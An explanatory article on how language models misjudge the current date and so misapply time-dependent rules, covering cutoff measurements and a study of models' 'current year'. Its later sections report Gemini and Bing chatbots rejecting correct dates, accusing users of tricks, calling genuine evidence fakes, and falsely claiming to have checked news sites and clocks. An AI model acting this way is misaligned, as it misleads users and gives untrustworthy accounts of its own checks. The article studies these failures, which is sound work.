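# How AI systems should apply time-dependent rules when unsure of the current date

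## Knowledge cutoffs and the kinds of rule that depend on the date

A time-dependent rule is one whose correct application depends on the current date or on how much time has passed. Copyright terms, court deadlines, refund windows, minimum ages and press embargoes are examples. A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, has no built-in calendar. People nevertheless ask these assistants whether a book is out of copyright or whether they can still return a purchase, and some businesses let the assistant decide. An assistant can have the text of a rule exactly right and still apply it wrongly because it assumes the wrong year.

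### Why a model has no clock

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a large collection of web pages, books and other writing. In post-training, further training on selected examples and human ratings turns it into an assistant. The result is a file of numbers, called weights, that developers normally don't change after release. If someone asks the model what year it is in the week of its release and again eighteen months later, it performs the same calculation with the same weights both times.

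The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. Models are released months after their cutoff and used long after that. For example, the company Anthropic says that its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 has reliable knowledge up to February 2025 and training data up to July 2025. It released the model on October 15, 2025. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial knowledge, reported test results for the model in November 2026, twenty-one months after its reliable knowledge ended.

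Newer models have a shorter lag between cutoff and release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 with a cutoff of April 30, and Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 on October 7 with a cutoff in June. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) had already noticed the lag narrowing in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. A shorter lag helps only partly, because time also passes after release. For Haiku 4.5, more than half of the twenty-one months came after release.

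Because a model's weights are fixed, it can learn the current date only from its input. Anything that supplies the date is a date source. The most obvious is the system prompt, the text that a developer or platform places before the conversation to instruct the model, which often includes the day's date. Tools such as a clock function or a web search can also supply it, and users mention dates in passing. Dated documents, such as an email with a header or a bank statement, show that the present is no earlier than the day they were produced.

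That floor can be much earlier than the true date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to January through September of that year. The search engine returned a page with a publication date of January 14 that contained news of the prize.

Some programs send a model a question with no date source at all. The model can then rely only on its knowledge of the world, which stops at the cutoff, and any general knowledge it has about how long developers take to release a model and how long people keep using it. The cutoff sets the earliest possible date, and the time before and after release is a reason to add a year or more. A model that doesn't add this time treats its cutoff as the present, so when it gets the date wrong, its guess is nearly always too early.

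### Stated and effective cutoffs

The stated cutoff is the one a developer publishes or writes into the system prompt. The effective cutoff is the date up to which tests show that a model's knowledge of a given subject is current. The two often differ by more than a month.

Part of the problem is what developers mean by a stated cutoff date. Paleka and colleagues point out that the date warns users when answers may start to become unreliable, and that no developer offers it as a guarantee that the model has no later information. Some developers mean only the pre-training data, although the human ratings they collect afterwards can introduce later facts. Others, including Mistral, have published no cutoff for their models. A stated cutoff can also be wrong, as GPT-5.4's was.

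Researchers therefore measure. The older way of doing so rests on perplexity, a score for how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of N words (strictly, word pieces), it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability the model gave to each word in view of the words before it. If the model gave every word a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20, as though it had chosen each time among twenty equally likely words. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an explainer from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, glosses perplexity as how "surprised" a model is by its input. Familiar text scores low.

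The first studies used perplexity to show that models go stale, a problem called temporal drift. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained a model on text up to September 2017 and tested it on articles from 2018 and 2019. Its perplexity was up to 16% higher than that of a control model whose training set was the same size but included text from those two years. The gap grew with distance from the end of training, and it grew fastest on proper names and numbers, which are common in rules. A smaller model trained on recent data could outperform one 60% larger trained without it. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2022) observed that many facts have an "expiration date" and trained models on text together with its timestamp. This improved recall of facts from the training period and brought the models' confidence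 about later facts closer to their accuracy.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, used perplexity to date a model's knowledge. They took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on every version, discarded the most extreme scores, averaged the rest by month, and took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The idea is that a model best predicts the version of an article closest to its training data.

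The method returned the expected date for some models. Pythia and two other models were trained on the Pile, a public dataset with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, and all three had their lowest perplexity for that month. But RedPajama's perplexity was lowest around the middle of 2019, nearly four years before the March 2023 Wikipedia copy in its training data.

The training data of these models were open, so Cheng and colleagues could look for causes, and they found two. One is that new web crawls contain old pages. Developers rely heavily on Common Crawl, a public archive that crawls the web repeatedly, and a crawl from 2023 contains versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's data came from versions older than 2023.

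The other cause is the imperfect removal of duplicates. Developers try to remove repeated text from their data, but they can miss copies of an article that differ in a few spaces or footnote numbers. The data may then contain many copies of an outdated version and only one of the newest. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site, but copies on other sites still gave the model an effective cutoff around January 2020.

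More thorough cleaning does not necessarily help. The Pile's makers had deliberately included the March 2020 copy three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a version of Pythia trained on deduplicated data, its effective cutoff was earlier, because the cleaning had removed the deliberate copies of the recent version but left stray copies of older ones. The effective cutoff depends on which version is most common in the data. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a person who asks a model with a stated cutoff of 2023 for tax advice, unaware that it reproduces the 2022 tax code.

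The *Dated Data* method needs access to a model's word probabilities, so it can't be used on many commercial models. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 13 models that had only been pre-trained, the method missed the end of the training data by 2.71 years on average. Estimates based on the verb tense a model chooses after a given year missed by 0.85 years. The comparison is slightly unfair because Cheng and colleagues were not looking for the last date in the data. They found a gap between that date and the date of the version a model reproduces best, and the latter is also the date that matters to someone who wants the current filing fee.

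### Newer measurements

The alternative is to ask the model questions about events over time and find where its answers get worse. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) uses 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. Nobody could have answered them reliably before the events happened. A second model graded each answer from 0 to 2, in close agreement with two human annotators. A statistical procedure then searched the sequence of grades for sudden drops.

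Many models' scores dropped twice. Claude Sonnet 4, with a stated cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The second drop fits the stated cutoff well, but the model's knowledge was already patchy for almost two years before it, which a single cutoff date doesn't show. The mismatch was larger for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Pęzik and colleagues list its stated cutoff as July 2024 but measured a cutoff of September 2023.

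Asking a model for its knowledge cutoff is not a reliable way to find it. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, gave its own cutoff as September 2021. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models' reports of their own knowledge using 2,226 dated facts about the US economy. GPT-5 picked the right value for 76% of the scored facts but reported knowing only 38%. When it reported not knowing the answer, it still picked correctly 61% of the time, compared with about 27% expected by chance. Other models overstate their knowledge. Meta's Llama 3.3 kept reporting that it knew the answers for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance.

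The most recent measurements come from Li and colleagues, who wrote 200 multiple-choice questions on financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a curve that starts at a high level, declines in a straight line and ends at a low level, and took the first month at the low level as the boundary of the model's knowledge. Two OpenAI models showed the reverse of the gap reported in *Dated Data*. Their boundaries were later than their stated cutoffs, by two months for GPT-6 Astra and four for GPT-5.6 Sol.

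| Model | Release | Stated cutoff | Measured cutoff | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | December 2023 | mid-2021 | Qian and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-120B | August 2025 | July 2024 | September 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
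| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |

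A boundary in *FinCutBench* marks the end of a decline in accuracy, so a model's knowledge of the months just before it may be sparse. Haiku 5.5's boundary is in June 2026, the same month as Anthropic's stated cutoff, but its accuracy began to fall in October 2025. The estimate for Sol is also uncertain. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on resampled questions, only a third of the runs gave June 2026, though nearly all of the runs that produced a boundary gave March or later, which is still after the stated cutoff.

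The two rows for Llama 3.3 give measured cutoffs about two years apart, because Pęzik and colleagues asked about news stories and Qian and colleagues asked about exact monthly figures such as inflation rates and closing share prices. A model's effective cutoff therefore depends on the subject. Haiku 5.5 reached its low level in March 2026 on questions about market movements and in August on economic data and policy. Google's documentation gives a cutoff of March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but January 2025 for some domains. None of these tests isolates statutes and regulations, so they don't show how current a given model's knowledge of the law is.

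As Paleka and colleagues note, a model's release date is a strict upper bound on its knowledge cutoff, provided the developer does not change the weights afterwards. The finished weights cannot have been trained on data from after their release. Unlike the cutoff, the release date is public and easy to check. The bound fails if a service switches to new weights under the old name without announcing it. It also covers only what is in the weights, and a system prompt can add later facts. In 2025, the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly told a model with a November 2024 cutoff who had become president that January.

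### Three doubts about a dated rule

A model applying a rule can be unsure about today's date, about what the rule prescribes for that date, and about whether someone has changed the rule since the cutoff. These doubts are easy to confuse, and *LLMLagBench* confuses them in one example.

Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per deciliter in factory workers calls for intervention. The model based its answer on the standards of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, which set higher, less protective thresholds, and did not mention that its information might be outdated. In a 2022 notice, OSHA said employers must remove workers from exposure at 60 micrograms in general industry and 50 in construction. Pęzik and colleagues object that the European Union limit is now 15 micrograms.

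The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/869* (2024) gave member states until April 9, 2026 to bring their laws into line. It sets a lead limit of 30 micrograms until December 31, 2028, and of 15 from January 1, 2029. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Limits down for on-the-job lead exposure* (2026), the Irish limit was 70 until the new rules took effect on April 10, 2026. So when *LLMLagBench* appeared in November 2025, the 15-microgram limit had been adopted but was not yet binding under the directive, and Irish employers were still subject to the limit of 70. An EU directive also does not make American thresholds outdated. The example still shows a confident answer that fails to mention a newer and stricter standard, but *LLMLagBench* makes a dating error too.

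For an Irish worker with a level of 40, a model may have the whole schedule right but be uncertain whether April 10, 2026 has passed. One line in the system prompt giving today's date removes that uncertainty. Another model may have the date but miss the transitional figure of 30 because it was trained on a good deal of text in which the European limit "is now 15." Its error is about what the rule prescribes, and reading the directive would correct it.

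Llama 3.1 has a stated cutoff of December 2023, and lawmakers adopted the directive in March 2024, so the model had no schedule to apply. A date in the prompt could have shown how much time had passed since the cutoff, during which rules might have changed, but it could not have supplied the schedule. This kind of doubt will persist, because the directive obliges the European Commission to reassess the lead limits by April 2029 and, where appropriate, to propose new ones.

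Qian and colleagues asked models to predict past economic figures, once without a date and once with an instruction to answer as of a day just before the period in question. With the instruction, the share of answers in which GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. The date changed how the model presented its answers but not the facts it drew on. The experiment used past dates, but there is no reason to expect a correct present date to do more, since it would tell the model what day it is without updating the rules the model learned in training.

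### Which way the error runs

A model without a date source tends to assume too early a date, which has a predictable effect on how it applies rules that change. Suppose a rule changes on date t, the true date is d, and the model assumes an earlier date a. The mistake does harm only if a < t ≤ d, because otherwise the rule gives the same result on both dates. When it does harm, the model is too strict if the change permits something and too lax if the change forbids or requires something.

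Take December 1, 2026 as the true date and a model that assumes December 1, 2025. Embargoes, public-domain boundaries and minimum ages all open a door at t, and the model keeps it shut:

- A hospital gave reporters trial results under an embargo that ended on March 3, 2026. The model declines to help with a story about findings that have been public for nine months.
- An author died in 1955. Where copyright lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, the books have been free since January 1, 2026, and the model will not reproduce a chapter.
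- A customer born in June 2008 is eighteen. The model computes seventeen and turns down the application.

New obligations, expiring permissions and refund windows close a door, and the model leaves it open:

- An Irish employer asks about the worker with a blood lead level of 40. The model compares it with the old limit of 70 and sees no problem, though the limit has been 30 since April.
- A street trader's temporary license ran out on August 31, 2026. The model confirms that the trader may set up a stall.
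- A shopper bought a coat on November 20, 2025, with thirty days to return it. The model counts 11 days and approves the refund. The true count is 376.

The changeover date for the age limit and the refund window depends on the person. This date, t, is the date of birth or purchase plus a fixed interval, but the inequality is the same for everyone.

People are also more likely to catch an assistant being too strict than being too lax. An eighteen-year-old whom an assistant takes for seventeen will usually protest, and so supply the missing information. The shopper with the coat has no reason to complain, and neither does the street trader until an inspector comes by. Developers who judge the size of the problem from user complaints will therefore probably see too many cases of strictness and too few of laxness.

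A model that is unsure of the date can't be cautious about every rule by assuming an early one. An early date is cautious for embargoes but reckless for the lead limit, and a deliberately late date reverses this. For some other rules, neither choice is reliably cautious. A legislature that resets a tax rate every January may raise or lower it, so last year's figure may be too high or too low.

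## An experiment that found two current years in one model

The inequality in the previous section uses a single assumed date for each model. In August 2026, van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford University published evidence that a model can have two, the year implied by its choice of verb tense and the year it gives when asked. In a finished assistant the two usually agree closely, but changing one often leaves the other unchanged.

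### The year in the grammar

People write "in 1960 there was" and "in 2050 there will be." A model trained on their text picks up the same pattern, and the year at which it switches tense is a clue to what it treats as the present. In the associative task, van Adrichem and colleagues gave a model the words "In [year] there" and read off the probability of each possible next word. The associative year is the first year for which the present and future forms are together more probable than the past forms:

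associative year = the smallest y for which p(was, were | y) < p(is, are, will | y).

The experiment groups the present tense with the future because "In 2025 there is" can begin a sentence about a future event, such as "In 2025 there is an election scheduled." The five words accounted for more than 90% of the probability, on average, in every model in the main comparison. The switch also appeared with other openings, and in sentences that put the verb before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2019."

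The main comparison covered 13 base models, which have been pre-trained but not post-trained. On average, the associative year missed the end of their training data by 0.85 years, or about ten months. It was correct for four models, one or two years early for eight, and a year late for one, so the tense these models use tends to lag slightly behind even their own data. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error only to nine months. More than half of the remaining error came from OLMo2-7B, whose data ended in December 2023 but which switched tense at January 2029.

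Ai2 publishes the training data for its OLMo 2 models, so van Adrichem and colleagues could check where the associative year originates. Ai2 pre-trained these models in two stages, first on a broad collection of web text and then on a smaller, curated one. In a sample from each stage, the researchers counted which verbs followed the phrase "In [year] there." The counts switched from past-tense verbs to present- and future-tense ones at 2020 in the first stage and at 2024 in the second. Between the stages, the associative year moved from 2021 to 2023 in OLMo2-1B, which has 1 billion parameters (weights), and from 2022 to 2024 in OLMo2-7B, which has 7 billion. Both models' associative years then stayed roughly the same through post-training. The associative year therefore comes from how people wrote about years in the pre-training text.

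### The year a model gives when asked

In the declarative task, Van Adrichem and colleagues asked the model for the current year with ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the answers to get the declarative year.

The base models' declarative years were too early, even though both models were trained on text from 2023. After pre-training, OLMo2-1B had a declarative year of 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the prompts, and it assigned its chosen year an average probability of only 6%. OLMo2-7B had a declarative year of 2016.

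Supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, changed this. Developers train the model on example requests paired with good responses. After this step, both models answered 2023 to all ten prompts, with an average probability of 60% for the smaller model and 53% for the larger. Later post-training steps made little difference.

Fine-tuning could have this effect by teaching the model to answer questions consistently, or by supplying the year through the dates in the examples. To separate these two explanations, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2-1B again on altered data. In one version they deleted every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of them. The resulting model gave 2021 on nine of the ten prompts and no year on the other, with an average probability of 19%. A control model, fine-tuned on the unaltered examples, gave 2023 with a probability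 of 48%.

The experiment also included eight models trained on all the examples, but with every four-digit number shifted up or down by a constant, so that 2023 became 1988 for one model and 2223 for another. The declarative year matched the shift exactly in seven of the eight models and was one year off in the other. Practice in answering questions had made the answers consistent, and the years in the examples largely determined which year the model gave. A developer who reuses old fine-tuning examples could therefore produce an assistant that, without a date source, names a year well before its knowledge cutoff.

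### Two mechanisms, one of them elusive

Van Adrichem and colleagues also looked for where in the model each year takes effect. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which represents every word piece as a long list of numbers. Suppose a model has read "In 1960 there" and is about to predict "was." An experimenter replaces part of the numbers that represent the year with the matching part from a run on "In 2050 there." If the model now predicts "will," the replaced part carried the information that decides the tense.

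In OLMo2-7B, one weighted sum of those numbers was enough, and the researchers found such a sum in each of layers 4 to 22. As a control, swapping a randomly chosen sum gave the expected tense in only 14% of cases, which is the share in which both years called for the same tense anyway. In a second control, the same search in an untrained model found nothing. Numbers taken from arithmetic prompts such as "999 - 1 + 1789 is" worked as substitutes in the early layers but mostly failed in the later ones, so the model seems to treat anything that looks like a year as a year at first and to take context into account later. The researchers compare the process to factual recall, with the model looking up a tense for a year much as it looks up a capital for a country.

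In a cruder intervention, the researchers switched off the output of five consecutive layers at one position in the text and measured how much the prediction changed. On the tense task, the year mattered in the early layers and the last word mattered in the late ones. On the declarative task, they tried four wordings, including "What is the current year?" and "Date today:". The first word of the prompt often had the most influence, probably because models direct much of their attention there regardless of what the word is. Otherwise, the important positions and layers changed with the wording.

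There is good evidence for a mechanism behind the associative year. The evidence that the declarative year lacks a consistent mechanism is weaker, because it rests on a failed search in one model with the less precise of the two tools. Attempts to change the two years provide better evidence that they are separate.

### Attempts to change the year

The easiest way to set a model's current year is to state it in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the line "The current year is [target year]" with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. In a version of OLMo2-1B that they had fine-tuned with a similar line in the system prompt, the declarative year matched the target in 94.6% of cases and the associative year in 1.7%. In the control model, which had no such training, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

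The other two methods change the model's weights. They are the fine-tuning on shifted years described above and weight editing, which makes a small, calculated change to a few layers. The researchers used one editing technique, ROME, to change the model's answer to "The current year is," and another, MEMIT, to change which tense it uses with which years. Each cell below gives the declarative year first and the associative year second. All results are for versions of OLMo2-1B.

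| Target | System prompt, after training with one | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit aimed at the declarative year | Edit aimed at the associative year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
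| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Under every system prompt, the associative year of these small models stayed between 2019 and 2030. Only 12 of the 351 targets fall in that range, so the highest possible score was 3.4%, and the actual 1.7% should not be read as a failure rate for ordinary dates. A platform normally gives its assistant a date within a few years of the cutoff, and for the one such target in the table, 2029, the tense did match. The experiment shows that a system prompt could not shift these models' grammar to 1988 or 2223, but it is much weaker evidence about a gap of eighteen months.

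Fine-tuning on shifted years matched the associative year for one of the eight models. It appears to have come close for the 2041 and 2058 models too, but a second measure makes this doubtful. Van Adrichem and colleagues also scored each model's tenses for every year from 1900 to 2250, with zero as a perfect score. The 2041 and 2058 models scored 1.24 and 1.52, worse than a model would score by giving past and future tense even odds for every year. The year at which these models switched tense had moved, but they did not consistently use the past tense before it and the future tense after it.

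The edit to the declarative year hit every target year. The edit to the associative year came within six years of every target and hit five exactly. Neither edit carried over to the other year. The researchers do not report applying both edits to the same model, so a developer might still be able to change both years by combining them.

They also tried the system prompt on larger and newer models, which they lacked the computing power to retrain or edit. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B did best. Its declarative year matched every target, and its associative year matched 53.3% of them. The prompt did change that model's grammar, because an associative year that stayed within a few years of the cutoff would have matched far fewer targets. Qwen3.5-9B also had a perfect declarative score but matched the associative year in only 1.1% of cases. Size alone does not explain such differences, since Google's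 Gemma 3 did better with 4 billion parameters (39.9%) than with 27 billion (25.6%). These figures don't show how the much larger models behind commercial assistants would score.

### Other evidence on time inside models

Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that tense is hard to change by prompting because pre-training text contains so many pairings of years and verbs. They cite *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026), which shows mathematically that patterns of words occurring together can produce the smooth line along which models arrange historical years and the circle in which they arrange the months. The circle remained even when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months together. This fits the suggestion but does not test it, because the researchers removed sentences from training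 data rather than adding a line to a prompt.

An earlier study, *The Other Mind* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), looked for a model's present differently. *The Other Mind* asked 12 models to rate the similarity of pairs of years and looked for the point where neighboring years seemed least alike, on the theory that people and models make the finest distinctions near their own time. That point was 2024 for GPT-4o, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B. The 2010 figure is hard to reconcile with a training cutoff of December 2023, and with the associative year of 2022 that the Stanford group measured for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The mismatch is more likely to come from noise in the method than from a third notion of the present. Li, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that other properties of the numbers affect the estimates.

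Research on the internal features that respond to years suggests that a model's sense of time is easier to remove than to redirect. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, studied three models of up to 4 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, they found 31 features that were active for every year tested. Suppressing them cut the model's score on questions about 2020 from 0.91 to 0.38, while suppressing 31 random features cut it only to 0.74. On questions that named no year, amplifying about 40 features specific to 2020 raised the score for 2020 answers from 0.07 to 0.18, compared with 0.35 when the question named the year. The same procedure for 2024 had almost no effect. *Time Travel Engine* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related technique that shifts a model's internal states along a historical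 axis. This technique might move both years at once, but the Stanford group did not try it.

Naming the year in the question does have a traceable effect. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, gave four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters sentences such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for," where the right club depends on the year. The year affected the answer by two routes. In the early and middle layers, the models combined it with the name to represent Ronaldo as of 2010. From the middle layers on, information about the year also passed directly to the final word of the prompt. The two effects were roughly additive and together accounted for 69% to 90% of the year's influence on the answer.

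Niwa and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly for at least two years that had different answers. Their study therefore explains how a named year selects a fact when it succeeds, but does not show how often it succeeds. The year also appeared in the sentence itself. When the date is in the system prompt and the question asks about the "current" rule, the model must first connect the two, and the study did not test that step.

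### What a correct date proves

An assistant that gives today's date correctly has a working date source on that occasion, but it may only be reading the date. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) left the system prompt empty and found that GPT-5.1 could still give the date, because the provider inserts it where the user can't see it. The same model might give a different year on a platform that doesn't insert the date.

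Naming the correct year is also no evidence that a model's facts are up to date. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked the OLMo 2 models about 18 recurring titles and events, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics, and checked whether each answer was current as of 2023. Base models gave the current answer 4% of the time and an older one 81% of the time. The fine-tuned models, which had named 2023 on every declarative prompt, gave the current answer 25% of the time and declined to answer 54% of the time. Supplying a date might not have helped, since GPT-5's accuracy barely changed when Qian and colleagues told it to answer as of another day.

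The models' choice of tense is also unreliable when a sentence names an event but no year. The OLMo 2 models still favored the past tense after "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there," which refers to 2028. Legal texts often set dates by events, such as an election or the entry into force of another act.

None of these experiments tested whether a model could apply a rule, and the consequences probably depend on how the rule uses the date. To check a refund window, an assistant can write out today's date and the purchase date and subtract, which may need only the declarative year. Describing the status of a license requires choosing a tense. An assistant with December 1, 2026 in its system prompt could state that date correctly and still write that a license ending on August 31 "will expire." This is a conjecture, though it would be consistent with the Stanford results. It is also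 possible that a model whose tense lags by a year would still apply every rule correctly.

The Stanford measurements have other limits. They cover only English and open models of at most 27 billion parameters, and all the retraining and editing was done on a 1-billion-parameter model. They are also mostly in whole years. An assistant can have the right year and still be off by eleven months, which is enough to misjudge any thirty-day window.

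The missing test will need more than two dates. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked nine open models questions whose answers do not depend on time, changing only the date in the system prompt to each day of 2024. Accuracy varied by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and up to 14 on math problems, and no date was consistently better than another. If a model decides a case differently when the prompt gives the day before a rule change rather than the day after, the cause may be the new rule or this noise. Testing several dates on each side of the change would help to tell them apart.

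## Gemini 3 and its refusal to believe the date

A model can also receive the correct date and reject it. On November 17, 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was testing the model with early access. When he told it that the year was 2025, it insisted that the year was 2024 and accused him of trying to trick it.

TechCrunch described the exchange that month, in a report that BusinessGhana reprinted. Karpathy gave the model news articles, images and Google search results. Gemini called them AI-generated fakes and listed "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool. Once he did, Gemini found the same headlines itself, including one about a delay to the video game Grand Theft Auto VI, and conceded that its "internal clock was wrong."

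Gemini has no internal clock. TechCrunch attributed the mistake to pre-training data that ended in 2024. Google's developer guide, in a copy kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026), gives a cutoff of January 2025 for every Gemini 3 model it lists. The cutoff explains why the model could not name the year unaided, but not why it rejected the year when Karpathy supplied it. Karpathy's evidence was genuine, so Gemini must have invented the supposed giveaways or misread harmless details.

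This is one person's account of one conversation, but other users have described similar ones, both before and since.

### Bing and Gemini 2.5

In February 2023, a user asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot where to see *Avatar: The Way of Water*, which had opened in December 2022. Bing replied that the film was not out yet. It gave the date as February 12, 2023, and said that this was before December 16, 2022. Later in the conversation it insisted that the year was 2022 and suggested that the user's phone had a virus.

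Gemini 2.5 produced many such disputes in the spring of 2025. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer posted the model's reasoning after telling it that the date was April 3, 2025. The reasoning listed four possible explanations for the developer's statement: a typo, a mistaken belief, a test of the model's knowledge and a computer clock set to the wrong year. It did not include the possibility that the statement was true. The model then replied that according to its "internal system clock" the date was April 3, 2024, the same day and month the developer had given.

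Uploading documents did not correct the model's date either. In *Gemini 2.5 Web browsing cutoff of June 20, 2024?*, a user uploaded four web pages about events in early 2025. The model described them as consistent with each other and with the user's date of March 31, 2025, but still gave the date as June 20, 2024. It claimed to have verified this against the New York Times, the Associated Press and a website that shows the time. A developer in *Time craziness from the past* got a similar reply, in which Gemini claimed to have read the time website and found its own 2024 date there. A live page could not have shown that date, so either the tool returned an old copy or the model made up the result. A model's claim to have checked the date is therefore weak evidence that it has.

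The model could also state the right date and fail to use it. In *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, it reviewed a long document and gave the current date as April 3, 2025. It then objected that the document referred to future events, including fires in January 2025 and web pages the writer had consulted on April 1. Bing had made the same kind of mistake. Both cases fit the Stanford finding that a model can name one year while using grammar that fits another, but a simple failure to compare two dates would produce the same mistake.

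### Real news treated as fiction

Gemini 3 also writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Google shows users a lightly summarized version. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the writer of an AI newsletter described asking the model to edit a nonfiction piece. The system prompt correctly gave the date as November 18, 2025. In its reasoning, Gemini placed that date in the future, doubted that OpenAI's GPT-5 existed, and decided to treat the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario."

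The post also found that Gemini 3 could reproduce the BIG-bench canary string, a unique code that the benchmark's makers put in their files so that developers could filter them out of training data. Google therefore probably trained the model on some test material. That training might make ordinary requests resemble tests to the model, but the string alone does not show that it does.

Three months later, the programmer Jeff Kaufman reported in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) that the problem persisted even with search switched on. He asked who leads the US Department of War, and Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth. However, its reasoning about the news results it found included the line "That screams alternate reality or satire to me." When he asked which language models were the most advanced, Gemini classed GPT-5.2, which he was using at work, as a fictional projection.

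The clearest example of the error is Gemini's response to Kaufman's question about a broadcast by the vice president. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that the search results were "almost certainly simulated." The prompt gave the current time as February 12, 2026, which should have ended the confusion, but Gemini took the date as further evidence of a simulation.

Kaufman found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer but needed extra time and computation to do so. His examples are a few questions he chose himself, so they don't show how often the problem occurs.

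### Where the reasoning goes wrong

Gemini mistakenly treats its training cutoff as the current date. Any later document then appears to come from the future, which is impossible, so Gemini classifies it as an error, a forgery, a story or a test. Each step follows logically from the initial mistake.

The usual way to weigh such evidence is to compare two hypotheses. Either it is later than the cutoff and the documents are real, or it is not and someone has made them up. For independent documents,

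odds after = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ,

where each r is how many times likelier that document is if the later date is real than if someone invented it. Suppose a model starts out 1,000 to 1 in favor of 2024, and each document is 20 times likelier if the year is really 2025. Three documents multiply the odds by 8,000, which leaves them 8 to 1 in favor of 2025. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how quickly independent documents can overcome even a stubborn assumption.

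Documents that agree on the date are strong evidence only if they are independent. Articles from a dozen publishers would be hard to fake, but a user who supplies twelve screenshots could have faked them all, so together they count for little more than one. A user's unsupported statement of the date is weaker still, because it takes no effort to type and may be a mistake or a lie. Gemini was therefore right to give Karpathy's uploads less weight than results it found itself.

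Its much larger mistake was in the odds it started with. Given the usual lag between cutoff and use, the odds should have favored a later year before Karpathy typed a word. His statement was what a model should expect to hear from a user, and it was enough to establish that 2024 was over, though not to establish the exact day. (Putting numbers on the date itself is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

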